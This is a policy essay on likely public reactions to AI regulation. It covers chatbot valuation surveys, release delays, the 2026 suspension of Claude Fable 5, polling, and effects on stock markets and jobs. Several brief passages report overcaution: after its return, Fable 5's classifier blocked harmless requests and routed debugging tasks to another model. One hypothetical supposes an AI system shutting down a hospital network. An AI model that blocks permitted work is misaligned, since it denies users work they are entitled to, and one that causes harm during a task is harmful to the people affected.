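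Valuations varied widely around the average. Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11.40, just over half the price of a $20 subscription, while 12 per cent turned down $500. At the median, regular users valued access at about $37 a month more than infrequent users did.

These numbers suggest that losing every chatbot would be a moderate nuisance for the typical user, worth somewhat more than the €6.50 a month that the French fuel-tax rise would have cost the driver in the earlier example. It would be a serious loss for the 12 per cent, who amount to nearly 14 million American adults. That is plenty of people for a mass backlash if something took away all their tools at once.

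Very few rules would do that, and losing one chatbot is a much smaller loss than losing all of them. The survey found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access, and people who used several tools didn't value it significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a possible hint that the typical user could easily switch. But 28 per cent of the GPT-4o protesters who gave a reason said that nothing else was equivalent.

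Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, which is a common weakness in such research. People may name a high price for something and then manage perfectly well without it, or refuse a sum they would take in cash. The economists also capped the offers at $500, so the average could be too low.

### Why few people miss a model they have never used

The survey asked what people would accept to give up something they already had. Economists have repeatedly found that people demand more to part with a thing than they would pay to get it. A late release withholds a model users have never had, so they should mind it less than losing one they already work with or confide in.

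Supporters of the #keep4o campaign were protesting against a new release. OpenAI had given them GPT-5, which it called its most advanced model, but they wanted GPT-4o back. They would presumably have welcomed a review that delayed GPT-5 by two months.

The NSA review in the American AI Security Act could delay a release by 30 to 60 days, and releases are now frequent enough for this to matter. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in between. If a developer released a new version every 84 days, a 30-day delay to each would leave its customers one version behind for 30 of every 84 days, and a 60-day delay would leave them behind most of the time. But they would still get a new model every 84 days, so after the first delay progress would seem as fast as before.

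The actual delay could be shorter. A developer could give the NSA a model while its own staff were still testing it, so much of the review would overlap with work that had to happen anyway. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, thinks outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to do the job, according to MeriTalk. But a shortage of reviewers could not hold up a model indefinitely, because the developer could launch it if the review missed its deadline. The time needed to carry out the NSA's recommendations is harder to predict.

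The Commerce Department would presumably have to define the "substantial modifications" that require a new review. A broad definition could cause delays that are more noticeable to users. If a model wrongly blocked debugging requests and the fix had to wait for a review, programmers would know exactly which improvement was being delayed.

The surplus figures give a rough idea of how much value users would lose from a delay. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value of access rose by $26.50 a month, or about $3.30 for each month that passed. If better models caused the whole increase, receiving every model two months late would lose the average user about $6.60 a month in value, and the median user about $2. That assumption is generous, since people also found new uses for the models they had. The median loss is smaller than many of the price changes in the earlier examples, and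 it never appears on a bill. The slight fall in value per user after March also suggests that newer models don't always make access worth more.

### Late launches in the European Union

European customers are an exception because they can see what they are missing when a company launches in the United States but not in the EU. They can read American reviews of a product they can't use, which is sometimes a feature of a phone that cost them as much as it cost Americans. When a review delays a model everywhere, customers can't make that comparison because nobody has the model.

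The AI Act was not responsible for the best-known of these delays:

| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch, following questions from the Irish privacy regulator | Privacy (GDPR) |
| Meta AI | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024, after the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts, and launched in March 2025 | Privacy (GDPR) |
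| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold the features back, and brought them to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025 | Competition (Digital Markets Act) |

All three launches came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect. Apple objected to rules that make large platforms work with rivals' products, which it argued would put users' privacy and security at risk. The Digital Markets Act didn't forbid Apple Intelligence, so the delay was Apple's decision about how to respond to the law.

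It is less clear whether regulation delayed OpenAI's advanced voice mode. OpenAI released it widely to subscribers in September 2024 but left out the EU for about a month, and some people suspected that the reason was the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions at work or school. That ban didn't apply until February 2025. OpenAI also left out Britain and Switzerland, which the act doesn't cover, so the act can't be the whole explanation. But a company may hold back a product because it is unsure how a future law will apply, and outsiders have no good way to rule this out.

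Companies also have a motive to blame EU regulation for delays. Doing so puts pressure on the regulator, and may be easier than admitting that they are short of computing power or that a product isn't ready in German. Customers usually hear only the company's explanation, so they can link a late launch in one region to regulation far more easily than a delay that affects everyone, though they sometimes blame the wrong law. An angry iPhone owner in Madrid, for example, might well blame "European AI rules" for a delay caused by competition law.

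But none of these delays led to a protest nearly as large as the British petition against the Online Safety Act. Europeans could use other chatbots in the meantime, and most of the missing features arrived within a year.

### The five tests

The table below scores blocked requests, missing features and late releases on the five tests, in the same way as before. Among the earlier cases, only the rules that failed scored 4 or more.

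| Cost | Felt often? | Felt at once? | Traceable? | Hard to avoid? | Seen as unfair? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked on a few dangerous subjects | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | 2 |
| One chatbot suspended while rivals remain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 3.5 |
| Companion features banned everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4.5 |
| Every release delayed by 30 to 60 days | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | 1.5 |
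| Features withheld from one region | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 3.5 |

Some of these entries could change. Blocked requests would be more traceable if developers blamed the law in each refusal, much as they could add an "AI safety fee" to a bill. They would also seem less fair if the model's behavior was hidden from users, which is what upset researchers about Fable 5. A delay would be easier to notice if a company announced a model, demonstrated it and then said publicly that it was waiting for the NSA.

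The high score for a ban on companion features needs more caution, because the tests cover how a burden feels to the people who bear it but not how many of them there are. The interlock affected everyone who drove a 1974 car, whereas far fewer people depend on a chatbot for company. In Wilson's terms they bear a concentrated cost, so they are likely to organise and protest loudly, as the #keep4o campaign did, while most voters approve of the rule or ignore it.

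That could change as more people grow attached to chatbots. In the March 2026 survey, 22 per cent of users said they used AI for self-expression, which would be about 25 million American adults. Self-expression is a broader category than companionship, but if even a quarter of these people came to feel about a chatbot as the GPT-4o protesters did, a ban would hurt more than six million people.

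## What happened when the US government forced a model offline in 2026?

The closest American precedent for a shutdown order lasted 19 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a few trusted organisations. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

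The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality on the spot, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026) called the news "nuts" in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement of the same name. He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59pm, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

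The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic considered minor. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from rivals such as China and Russia, but here they worked as a rule on whether a model could be released. Only ten days earlier, the president's executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the government's letter as the most significant official intervention ever in an AI company's operations.

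Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to how the government had used its power. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The statement also supports letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

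On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This followed two weeks of negotiations, in which Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised officials early access to future models. Although repeal can be a sign of a backlash, public anger doesn't seem to have played much part here.

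### Subscribers and programmers

Users could easily see the cause. The error message that ended Willison's experiment contained an instruction to use Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's statement, which began with the government's order. Most of the burdens in the earlier examples were harder to trace.

Some users blamed the government. geekorthodox, in *Fable 5 Access Suspended*, had joined Claude Pro the day before, partly to try the new model, and wondered whether this was "more of government's eternal idiocy". A programmer who lost access mid-project wrote in the essay *Fable 5* that "Anthropic did not do this to me." These are only two people, both interested enough in AI to write about it, but their reaction differs from that of subscribers in the July pricing dispute, who blamed the company.

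Most subscribers lost fairly little. Their plans would have included Fable 5 only until 22 June, so the order took away about ten days of included access. They could still use every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8, which many had probably been using the week before.

People who had paid specifically for Fable 5 had more reason to be angry, and some asked for refunds. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based largely on Reddit posts, says that Anthropic offered partial refunds to customers who had joined or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Some Americans complained that they had cancelled in time but received no refund. Customers in the EU had more success because they have 14 days to cancel an online purchase. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* confirms this right for Europe and Britain, though the company deducts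 an amount based on how much the customer has used the service.

Nobody seems to have published a count of cancelled subscriptions, so it isn't clear how common such complaints were. Even a count would be an ambiguous measure of anger at the government, since someone who had joined for Fable 5 might cancel just because it was no longer available.

Very few people appear to have signed a petition. *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, which a user posted on Change.org on 13 June, had apparently collected 49 signatures by 23 June. It seems to be the only petition about the order. The British petition against the Online Safety Act, by comparison, passed 400,000 within days of the new age checks. Poor publicity could explain much of the difference, but if millions of people had badly wanted Fable 5 back, somebody would probably have started a more successful petition. (Neither petitions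 nor refund requests capture people who write to Congress instead, as saccharin users did.)

The reaction to Fable 5's return was mixed. Users now had lower limits and a classifier that blocked harmless requests more often. Rob Hallam, a developer quoted in IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid*, was "happy, but mostly disappointed". BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models, said Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the safeguards kept passing its tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified that result. If it is even roughly right, some programmers may have lost more from the new restrictions, which lasted longer, than from the suspension.

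### Security experts organise in two days

People whose work depended on the models responded much faster than ordinary subscribers. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter had more than 100 signatories on Sunday 14 June, two days after the suspension, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by Tuesday, and later reports put the total above 170.

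The signatories argued that the order would weaken American defences, since security teams use the same models to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Anthropic found that several weaker models could reproduce the work that had alarmed officials, which supports the signatories' complaint that the order was poorly targeted. But Anthropic was the company under restriction, and its finding concerns only one report, so it doesn't rule out other risks from Fable 5.

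Wilson would have expected this response to a policy whose burden falls on a small group. A few hundred specialists had a lot at stake, knew one another and could explain the harm to journalists, so they organised over a weekend. Their letter may have influenced the negotiations, but 170 experts are too few to count as a mass movement, and they argued for national defence rather than the rights of chatbot users.

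Business customers had a different worry, because many of them employ foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a client advisory titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

Nationality checks could make a similar order much less unpopular among Americans. Anthropic cut off American citizens only because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, and with checks in place it could have excluded only the foreigners. But every American would first have had to prove their citizenship to a chatbot company. That is much more intrusive than proving that they are over 18, so the checks might easily cause a bigger complaint than the one they prevent.

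### Foreign governments

Foreign leaders objected more loudly than American consumers did. The G7 met in Evian, France, the following week. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron said France wouldn't buy models that Washington could switch off overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Britain requested an exemption but didn't get one.

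Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed AI of its own. Clemens Fuest, head of the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, called for more European data centres, chip factories and power supplies. He estimated that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 per cent for the United States.

These reactions were mostly about dependence on another country, not safety rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the order "hasty and uninformed" but asked for clearer and stronger American regulation. An angry European customer could therefore favour more rules for frontier developers while resenting how this order worked.

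The order was aimed at foreigners, who can't vote out the officials responsible but can buy from other suppliers. If European governments and companies switched, American developers would lose sales and have another reason to lobby against similar orders. That might restrain a president, particularly one who wants other countries to depend on American technology, but the pressure would come from companies and diplomats.

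### A poll during the suspension

Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, six days into the suspension. Its poll appears to be the only one that asked about the dispute. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives the results by age:

| Percentage of respondents | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used Claude in the past 30 days | 9 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
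| Not familiar enough with the dispute to judge | 56 | 53 | 55 | 60 | 58 |
| Trusted the government more on the model's safety | 30 | 34 | 27 | 28 | 31 |
| Trusted Anthropic more | 14 | 13 | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| Want the government to have the final say in such disputes | 49 | 58 | 45 | 44 | 52 |
| Would let the government block a system found to pose a risk | 81 | 80 | 77 | 82 | 84 |

The small number of Claude users largely explains the muted reaction. Verasight found that 9 per cent had used Claude in the past month, but it asked only the 1,622 people who had heard of at least one AI tool, so the share of all adults is slightly lower. Even that share overstates how many people lost Fable 5, because it includes users of any version of Claude, and Fable 5 had been available for less than four days of that month. Anthropic's statement described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of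 people" but gave no figure for how many had ever used it.

More than half of respondents said they didn't know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. That is surprising for the most dramatic American intervention in AI so far, although only 51 per cent had heard of Claude at all. This low awareness limited how many people could be angry about the order.

Respondents who chose a side favoured the government over Anthropic by about two to one. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republicans did so by 38 per cent to 9, which may partly reflect loyalty to a Republican administration. But Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic on this question, even though many presumably dislike President Trump.

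The exact margin is less reliable. The published question is about whom respondents trust more "to determine whether the model is safe", but it doesn't identify the model. Respondents presumably read an introduction to the dispute first, but the published report omits it. An introduction that stressed hackers and national security would have helped the government, while one that described an unexplained order would have helped Anthropic. The 56 per cent figure is probably more reliable, because an introduction, if it had any effect on it, would most likely have made people feel better informed than they had been.

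The 81 per cent support for blocking powers has a different weakness. (A later summary, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), gives 80 per cent, presumably because of rounding.) The question described the system as "found to pose a risk", which Anthropic disputed in this case, and asked about blocking a release, not taking away a model that people already use. Still, four in five people supported such a power while the government was using a very similar one. Without results for the same question from before 12 June, it isn't possible to tell whether the suspension had changed anyone's mind.

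Being a likely Claude user doesn't seem to have made people much more hostile to government control. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use Claude and also the most likely to want the government to have the final say. But age is a poor proxy for Claude use. Verasight didn't publish Claude users' answers separately, and it surveyed only about 150 of them, so the margin of error for that group would have been around eight percentage points.

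A poll from an earlier dispute suggests that Americans do not simply defer to the government on national security. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and officials were seeking to punish it. Morning Consult (2026) surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Of these, 47 per cent saw penalising Anthropic as government overreach, while 29 per cent saw it as necessary for national security. The poll also found that 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, while 35 per cent supported it.

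The government cited national security both times, but in February it wanted fewer limits on AI and in June it wanted more. Perhaps people mostly sided with whoever seemed more cautious. This is only a guess, because the two polls asked quite different questions, but it fits the June respondents' willingness to let the government block risky systems.

### If the product had been ChatGPT

The government took Fable 5 away suddenly and with little explanation, and users knew who had done it, but not even the beginnings of a popular revolt followed. This is good evidence that those conditions alone aren't enough to cause a backlash. The case is a weak guide to a longer shutdown of a more popular product, though, because people had barely started to use Fable 5, they had good alternatives, and Anthropic told them from the first evening that it was trying to restore access.

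An order that took ChatGPT offline for several months could affect far more people. In Verasight's survey, 40 per cent of recent AI users named ChatGPT as the tool they used most and 4 per cent named Claude, or about 28 per cent and 3 per cent of all adults. Claude users didn't all lose the whole of Claude in June, but even if they had, the ChatGPT order could leave nearly ten times as many people without their main AI tool.

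ChatGPT users have also had much longer to grow attached to it. Some have used it for four years and keep old conversations there that they still need. The GPT-4o protest was over a single version, but an order against the whole service would remove every version and affect even people who never cared which one they used.

On the five tests, the two cases might score like this:

| Case | Felt often? | Felt at once? | Traceable? | Hard to avoid? | Seen as unfair? | Score |
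|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 withdrawn for 19 days | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 3 |
| ChatGPT withdrawn for months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 4 |

Among the historical cases, only the rules that failed scored 4 or more. The most doubtful entry is whether people could easily avoid the loss of ChatGPT, since many could. In the survey, 45 per cent had used ChatGPT in the past month and 46 per cent had used Google's Gemini, but only 72 per cent had used any AI tool. So at least 19 per cent, or roughly four in ten ChatGPT users, must have used both and would already know how to use a replacement.

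But rivals might not have enough computing power for everyone else. If tens of millions of people moved to Gemini and Claude in the same week, Google and Anthropic might have to lower their usage limits or stop accepting new customers. People who had never used ChatGPT would then also notice the order. This didn't happen in June, since Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models.

The length of the order would matter at least as much. For a few weeks, most people can put off a project or make do with another tool, and a company has good reason to negotiate quietly. After three months, OpenAI would have lost a lot of revenue and might decide it had nothing to gain by waiting. It could email its customers the names of the officials responsible and a link to write to Congress. An opposition politician would have time to take up the cause, and every member of Congress would have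 to say whether they supported the ban.

A clear reason for the order could outweigh much of this. If ChatGPT had just helped somebody kill a dozen people, many users would probably accept its withdrawal, at least until OpenAI fixed the problem. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of its concern. That was tolerable when the order lasted 19 days and affected a model few people had used, but it would be very hard to sustain an order for months without a clear explanation if it affected a product that more than a quarter of adults rely on most.

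Officials could also choose a narrower order, as the Kill Switch Act would allow. If they withdrew only OpenAI's newest model and left older versions running, ChatGPT users would be in roughly the same position as Claude users were in June.

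## Would limits on AI development reach people's savings and jobs?

A training cap or a long pause could cost people money even if they have never used a chatbot. Their retirement savings may include shares in chipmakers, and their jobs may depend on data-centre construction.

### From a training cap to a share price

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn. If Congress capped the computing power that developers could use for training, investors would expect them to buy fewer chips. Nvidia's shares could fall the day the cap passed, before the company lost any orders, or earlier, once the bill looked likely to pass.

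The losses would then spread to other firms. Neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out computing power, borrow heavily to build data centres and need rent from tenants to repay the loans. If some defaulted, their lenders would lose money too. The European Central Bank has warned that these debts are hard to assess, partly because AI companies own stakes in one another and have promised one another business, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

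The largest cloud companies might not lose as much. When chip and neocloud shares fell on 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections, Amazon and its peers held up because investors hoped slower construction would reduce the companies' spending, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026). Their shares fell with the rest a day later.

The effect would depend heavily on the kind of limit. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would probably have little effect on chip orders. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause has no fixed end and might last one year or five. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until Congress adopts a set of safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Investors can plan around a 90-day wait, but they would struggle to value a company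 that could not set a release date for its next product.

A shutdown order against one developer would mostly send its customers to rivals, so the market as a whole might barely move, but the developer's shareholders would suffer. Anthropic was private when the government forced Fable 5 offline in June. It went public on 19 November, so a similar order today could lower its share price within minutes.

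### How much of the market depends on AI

Estimates of the AI-linked share of the American stock market depend on how "AI-linked" is defined. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) lists 41 such companies, which made up 48.7 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The list comes from a JPMorgan strategist and consists of 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Bianco published it in October, just after the market's peak, and AI shares have since fallen more than most other shares.

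*The $42 Trillion AI Economy* (Hoffman, 2026), a study for a site that compares brokers, counted 218 companies and put their share at 62 per cent. The official technology sector, a narrower measure, was still above 35 per cent in early November, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). It leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which are among the biggest spenders on data centres.

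The broader the definition, the less a development limit would hurt the average company in it. Amazon, for example, would still sell groceries during a pause. The companies in Hoffman's 62 per cent would therefore probably not all fall as far as a chipmaker.

### A $100,000 retirement account

A simple formula gives the direct loss to a saver:

*Loss = savings × share of savings in stocks × AI-linked share of those stocks × fall in AI-linked prices*

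A $100,000 retirement account with 60 per cent in shares, 40 per cent of them AI-linked, would lose $6,000 if AI-linked shares fell by 25 per cent ($100,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25). If 48.7 per cent of the shares were AI-linked, which is Bianco's figure, the loss would be about $7,300. The 40 per cent figure may suit a typical account better, since many also hold foreign shares and smaller companies.

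The example assumes that other shares don't move. If they fell by 10 per cent in sympathy, the account would lose another $3,600.

Results differ enormously between households. These are illustrations, all with the same 25 per cent fall:

| Household | Savings | In shares | AI-linked part of shares | Loss | Loss as part of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | $5,000 in a bank | 0% | None | $0 | 0% |
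| Worker in their twenties | $15,000 | 90% | 40% | $1,350 | 9% |
| The example above | $100,000 | 60% | 40% | $6,000 | 6% |
| Retired couple | $500,000 | 40% | 40% | $20,000 | 4% |
| Wealthy family | $3 million | 70% | 40% | $210,000 | 7% |
| Investor who owns only AI shares | $30,000 | 100% | 100% | $7,500 | 25% |

The retired couple would probably be angrier than the young worker, despite losing a smaller part of their savings. They need the money soon, while the worker has decades to recover and can meanwhile buy shares more cheaply.

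Many people would lose little or nothing directly. In the Federal Reserve's latest three-yearly survey, covered in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), only 19 per cent of families owned shares directly, and their typical holding was $30,000, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026). If shares held through retirement accounts and funds are included, about 58 per cent of families owned some in the 2022 survey, but only about a third of families in the poorer half by income did.

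The amounts at stake are also very unequal. Median net worth was $33,000 for households headed by someone under 35 and $504,000 for those headed by someone 75 or over, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* For the richest tenth of families, it was $3.6 million. Net worth includes homes, so these figures overstate what people have in the stock market. About a fifth of households were behind on their debts, and they probably have more pressing problems than a fall in Nvidia's shares.

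People with traditional pensions have some protection too, because their employer promises a fixed payment and has to cover any shortfall. If the employer is a city or state, taxpayers may have to cover the shortfall, but they would have trouble connecting their tax bill to a training cap imposed several years earlier.

The people with the most to lose are therefore older and richer than average. They are a minority, but older people vote at high rates and wealthy people donate to campaigns, so politicians would hear from them.

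### Markets shrugged off the voluntary pauses

The S&P 500 hit an all-time high on 6 October 2026, shortly after AI developers had slowed down several times. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Amodei called for the industry to slow down in an essay published on 12 September. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, without setting an end date.

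This is fairly good evidence that the pauses did no lasting damage to share prices, but it can't rule out a brief fall after each announcement. The index also fell over September as a whole. Interest rates had risen late in the summer, which made it harder for neoclouds to borrow and gave investors another reason to sell.

A later delay gives a similar result. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, the S&P 500 rose by 0.6 per cent and an index of semiconductor shares by more than 2 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*. Investors apparently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though the rise doesn't mean they welcomed it, because the market was already rebounding.

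A voluntary pause might worry investors less than a legal one because a company can end its own pause when it becomes too expensive, and its rivals can keep buying chips in the meantime. A law could bind every developer at once, and none of them could decide when it ended. The calm in August and September is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to a long compulsory pause.

### The November sell-off

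The sell-off after the midterm elections is a better guide to how investors might react to a legal limit, although no such limit had passed. On Thursday 5 November the S&P 500 fell by 4.4 per cent. The Nasdaq-100, which contains many of the largest technology companies, fell by 6.4 per cent and lost $2.3 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Such a sad thing to watch’ Donald Trump points finger at Democrats*. Investors feared that the new Democratic majorities would slow the construction of data centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30 per cent of the American capacity due in 2028, as The Korea Times reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

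Limits on data centres aren't frontier AI rules, and most are more about electricity and water than dangerous models. But a strict cap on training would threaten the same chip orders. Investors seem to have cared much more about whether companies would keep building data centres than about whether OpenAI was training a model in a particular fortnight.

The losses also spread to South Korea, where the main share index fell by more than 8 per cent the next morning and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Only Have Yourselves To Blame!'*. Korean savers with shares in Samsung or SK Hynix, which make memory chips, would have no vote on an American pause.

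The election may not have caused the fall. The S&P 500 had risen by 1.6 per cent on the Wednesday, when the results were becoming clear, and Berkowitz (2026), in *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*, called the plunge an unusually delayed reaction. One fund manager expected divided government to produce "two years of nothing", which would mean few new AI laws of any kind.

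By 20 November the S&P 500 was more than 10 per cent below its October record (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*). If its shares had followed the index, the $100,000 account would have lost about $6,000, as in the example. The market's partial recovery by the end of the month would have reduced the loss to about $3,600.

Other bad news arrived in the same weeks. Nvidia's long-serving chief executive resigned. Anthropic's flotation raised $91 billion that investors might otherwise have put into other AI shares. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) also blames inflation of 3.8 per cent, new tariffs on 14 economies and the prospect of higher interest rates. A long pause would also coincide with other events that affect markets, so economists might argue for years about how much of a crash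 it had caused.

### Construction, growth and jobs

Lower share prices can hurt people who own no shares, because wealthy households spend less when their investments fall, and restaurants, builders and car dealers earn less as a result. The seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks to 20 November. If American households had owned all the shares and cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $120 billion, or 0.4 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. The true effect would be smaller because foreigners own many of the shares.

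A fall in construction would affect growth more directly. Times Leader's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies*, an Associated Press report on a survey of about 100,000 voters, calls the AI buildout the major driver of American growth but gives no figure. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 per cent of the economy. His figure exaggerates AI's contribution because it includes plenty of ordinary computers and software and doesn't subtract imports.

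Growth depends on how fast this spending rises, so a limit could slow the economy without cancelling anything already under way. Suppose companies spend $600 billion a year on AI buildings and equipment, and would have spent 25 per cent more next year. If a cap held spending flat, the economy would lose $150 billion of expected demand, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. If half of that money would have gone on imported chips, the domestic loss would be nearer 0.25 per cent. With the same share going on imports, a pause that halved current spending would reduce GDP by about 0.5 per cent compared with today, not counting the lost increase.

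Other industries would make up part of the loss, because they compete with data centres for loans, electricity and electricians, all of which would become cheaper. But this would take time. An electrician in rural Virginia, for example, can't immediately take a job on a housing estate in Arizona.

Construction workers would have the clearest grievance, because they would lose their jobs soon after the decision and often in the same few towns. A builder that laid off 800 people would have good reason to tell them which law was responsible. But some of their neighbours might be pleased. Voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres in November, according to Crowell & Moring, and a Michigan district elected William Lawrence, who campaigned against a local data centre and called for a pause in AI development. His support for a pause didn't prevent him from winning, but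 one victory in a strong year for Democrats can't show that the pause was popular.

A training cap would not immediately affect firms that use AI, because existing models would keep running. A shutdown order could stop a call centre or software team that depended on one model, at least until the firm switched to another or the provider supplied a backup. Slower progress might matter less to these firms than the AI industry suggests. Goldman Sachs analysts found that about two-thirds of executive teams at major American companies had discussed AI in their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence that it had raised productivity. Over the next year or two, a pause would probably do more damage through cancelled construction than through delays to new models.

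A pause might also protect some jobs from automation, which many workers fear. It would protect only work that today's models can't do, since employers could keep using the models they already have. An electrician who lost his job would know it, but an accountant who kept hers because a better model never arrived wouldn't know that the pause had helped her, and so would have no reason to thank Congress.

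### Who would get the blame

President Trump has already shown how a politician might connect a market fall to AI policy. After the sell-off on 5 November, he told Americans that the Democrats had caused their 401(k)s, or workplace retirement accounts, to drop. He repeated the claim three weeks later, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Spews Delusional Reason Markets Are Tanking*. Democrats had not yet taken control of Congress, let alone passed a law. The accusation would have been far more plausible if a real pause in AI development had come just before the sell-off.

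Trump had also claimed credit for the stock market's rise on 4 November. IBTimes UK's *Trump Takes Credit for Stock Market Surge After Democrats Win* points out that the market isn't reliable proof of a president's success one day and the opposition's guilt the next. Voters may notice this too, although no pollster seems to have asked them in those weeks whom they blamed for their losses.

A president who signed a pause into law could hardly blame the other party for it. Under divided government, a new law limiting AI development would need support from both parties unless Congress could override a veto, so each party would have some reason to defend it. An emergency order from a single official would be easier to attack.

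Voters could also blame a bubble. Infobae's *Una encuesta de la Universidad de Michigan detectó ansiedad de los estadounidenses* (2026) reports that Americans surveyed by the University of Michigan in October were already raising the subject unprompted, though high prices worried them more. Consumer confidence fell by 5 per cent among people with the largest share portfolios but rose among households with low or middling wealth. The interviews ended before the election, when AI shares had been sliding for about a month. This is limited evidence that a moderate market fall mainly bothers people who own a lot of shares.

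The bubble explanation for a crash would be more convincing if shares had been expensive before the pause. In October 2025 technology shares cost more than 32 times the profits that analysts expected for the following year. By 5 November 2026 they cost about 17 times expected profits for the year ahead, slightly less than the wider market. If a crash followed a pause now, it would be harder to argue that the shares had been overpriced and would have fallen anyway.

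People might also blame the developers, especially if an accident had led to the pause. Suppose an AI system shut down a hospital network, and the government stopped all training the next morning. Shares would probably have fallen even without the order, because investors would expect lawsuits and lost customers. Some might have fallen further without it.

| Effect of a development limit | When people would feel it | Traceability |
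|---|---|---|
| Lower share prices and retirement balances | At once, or before the law passes | High after a surprise order, much lower over several months |
| Cancelled construction | Within months | High for the workers, unless local bans or expensive loans also played a part |
| Disruption to firms that use AI | At once after a shutdown, hardly at all after a training cap | High after a shutdown |
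| Slower growth | Over a year or more | Low |
| Jobs protected from automation | Over several years | Very low |

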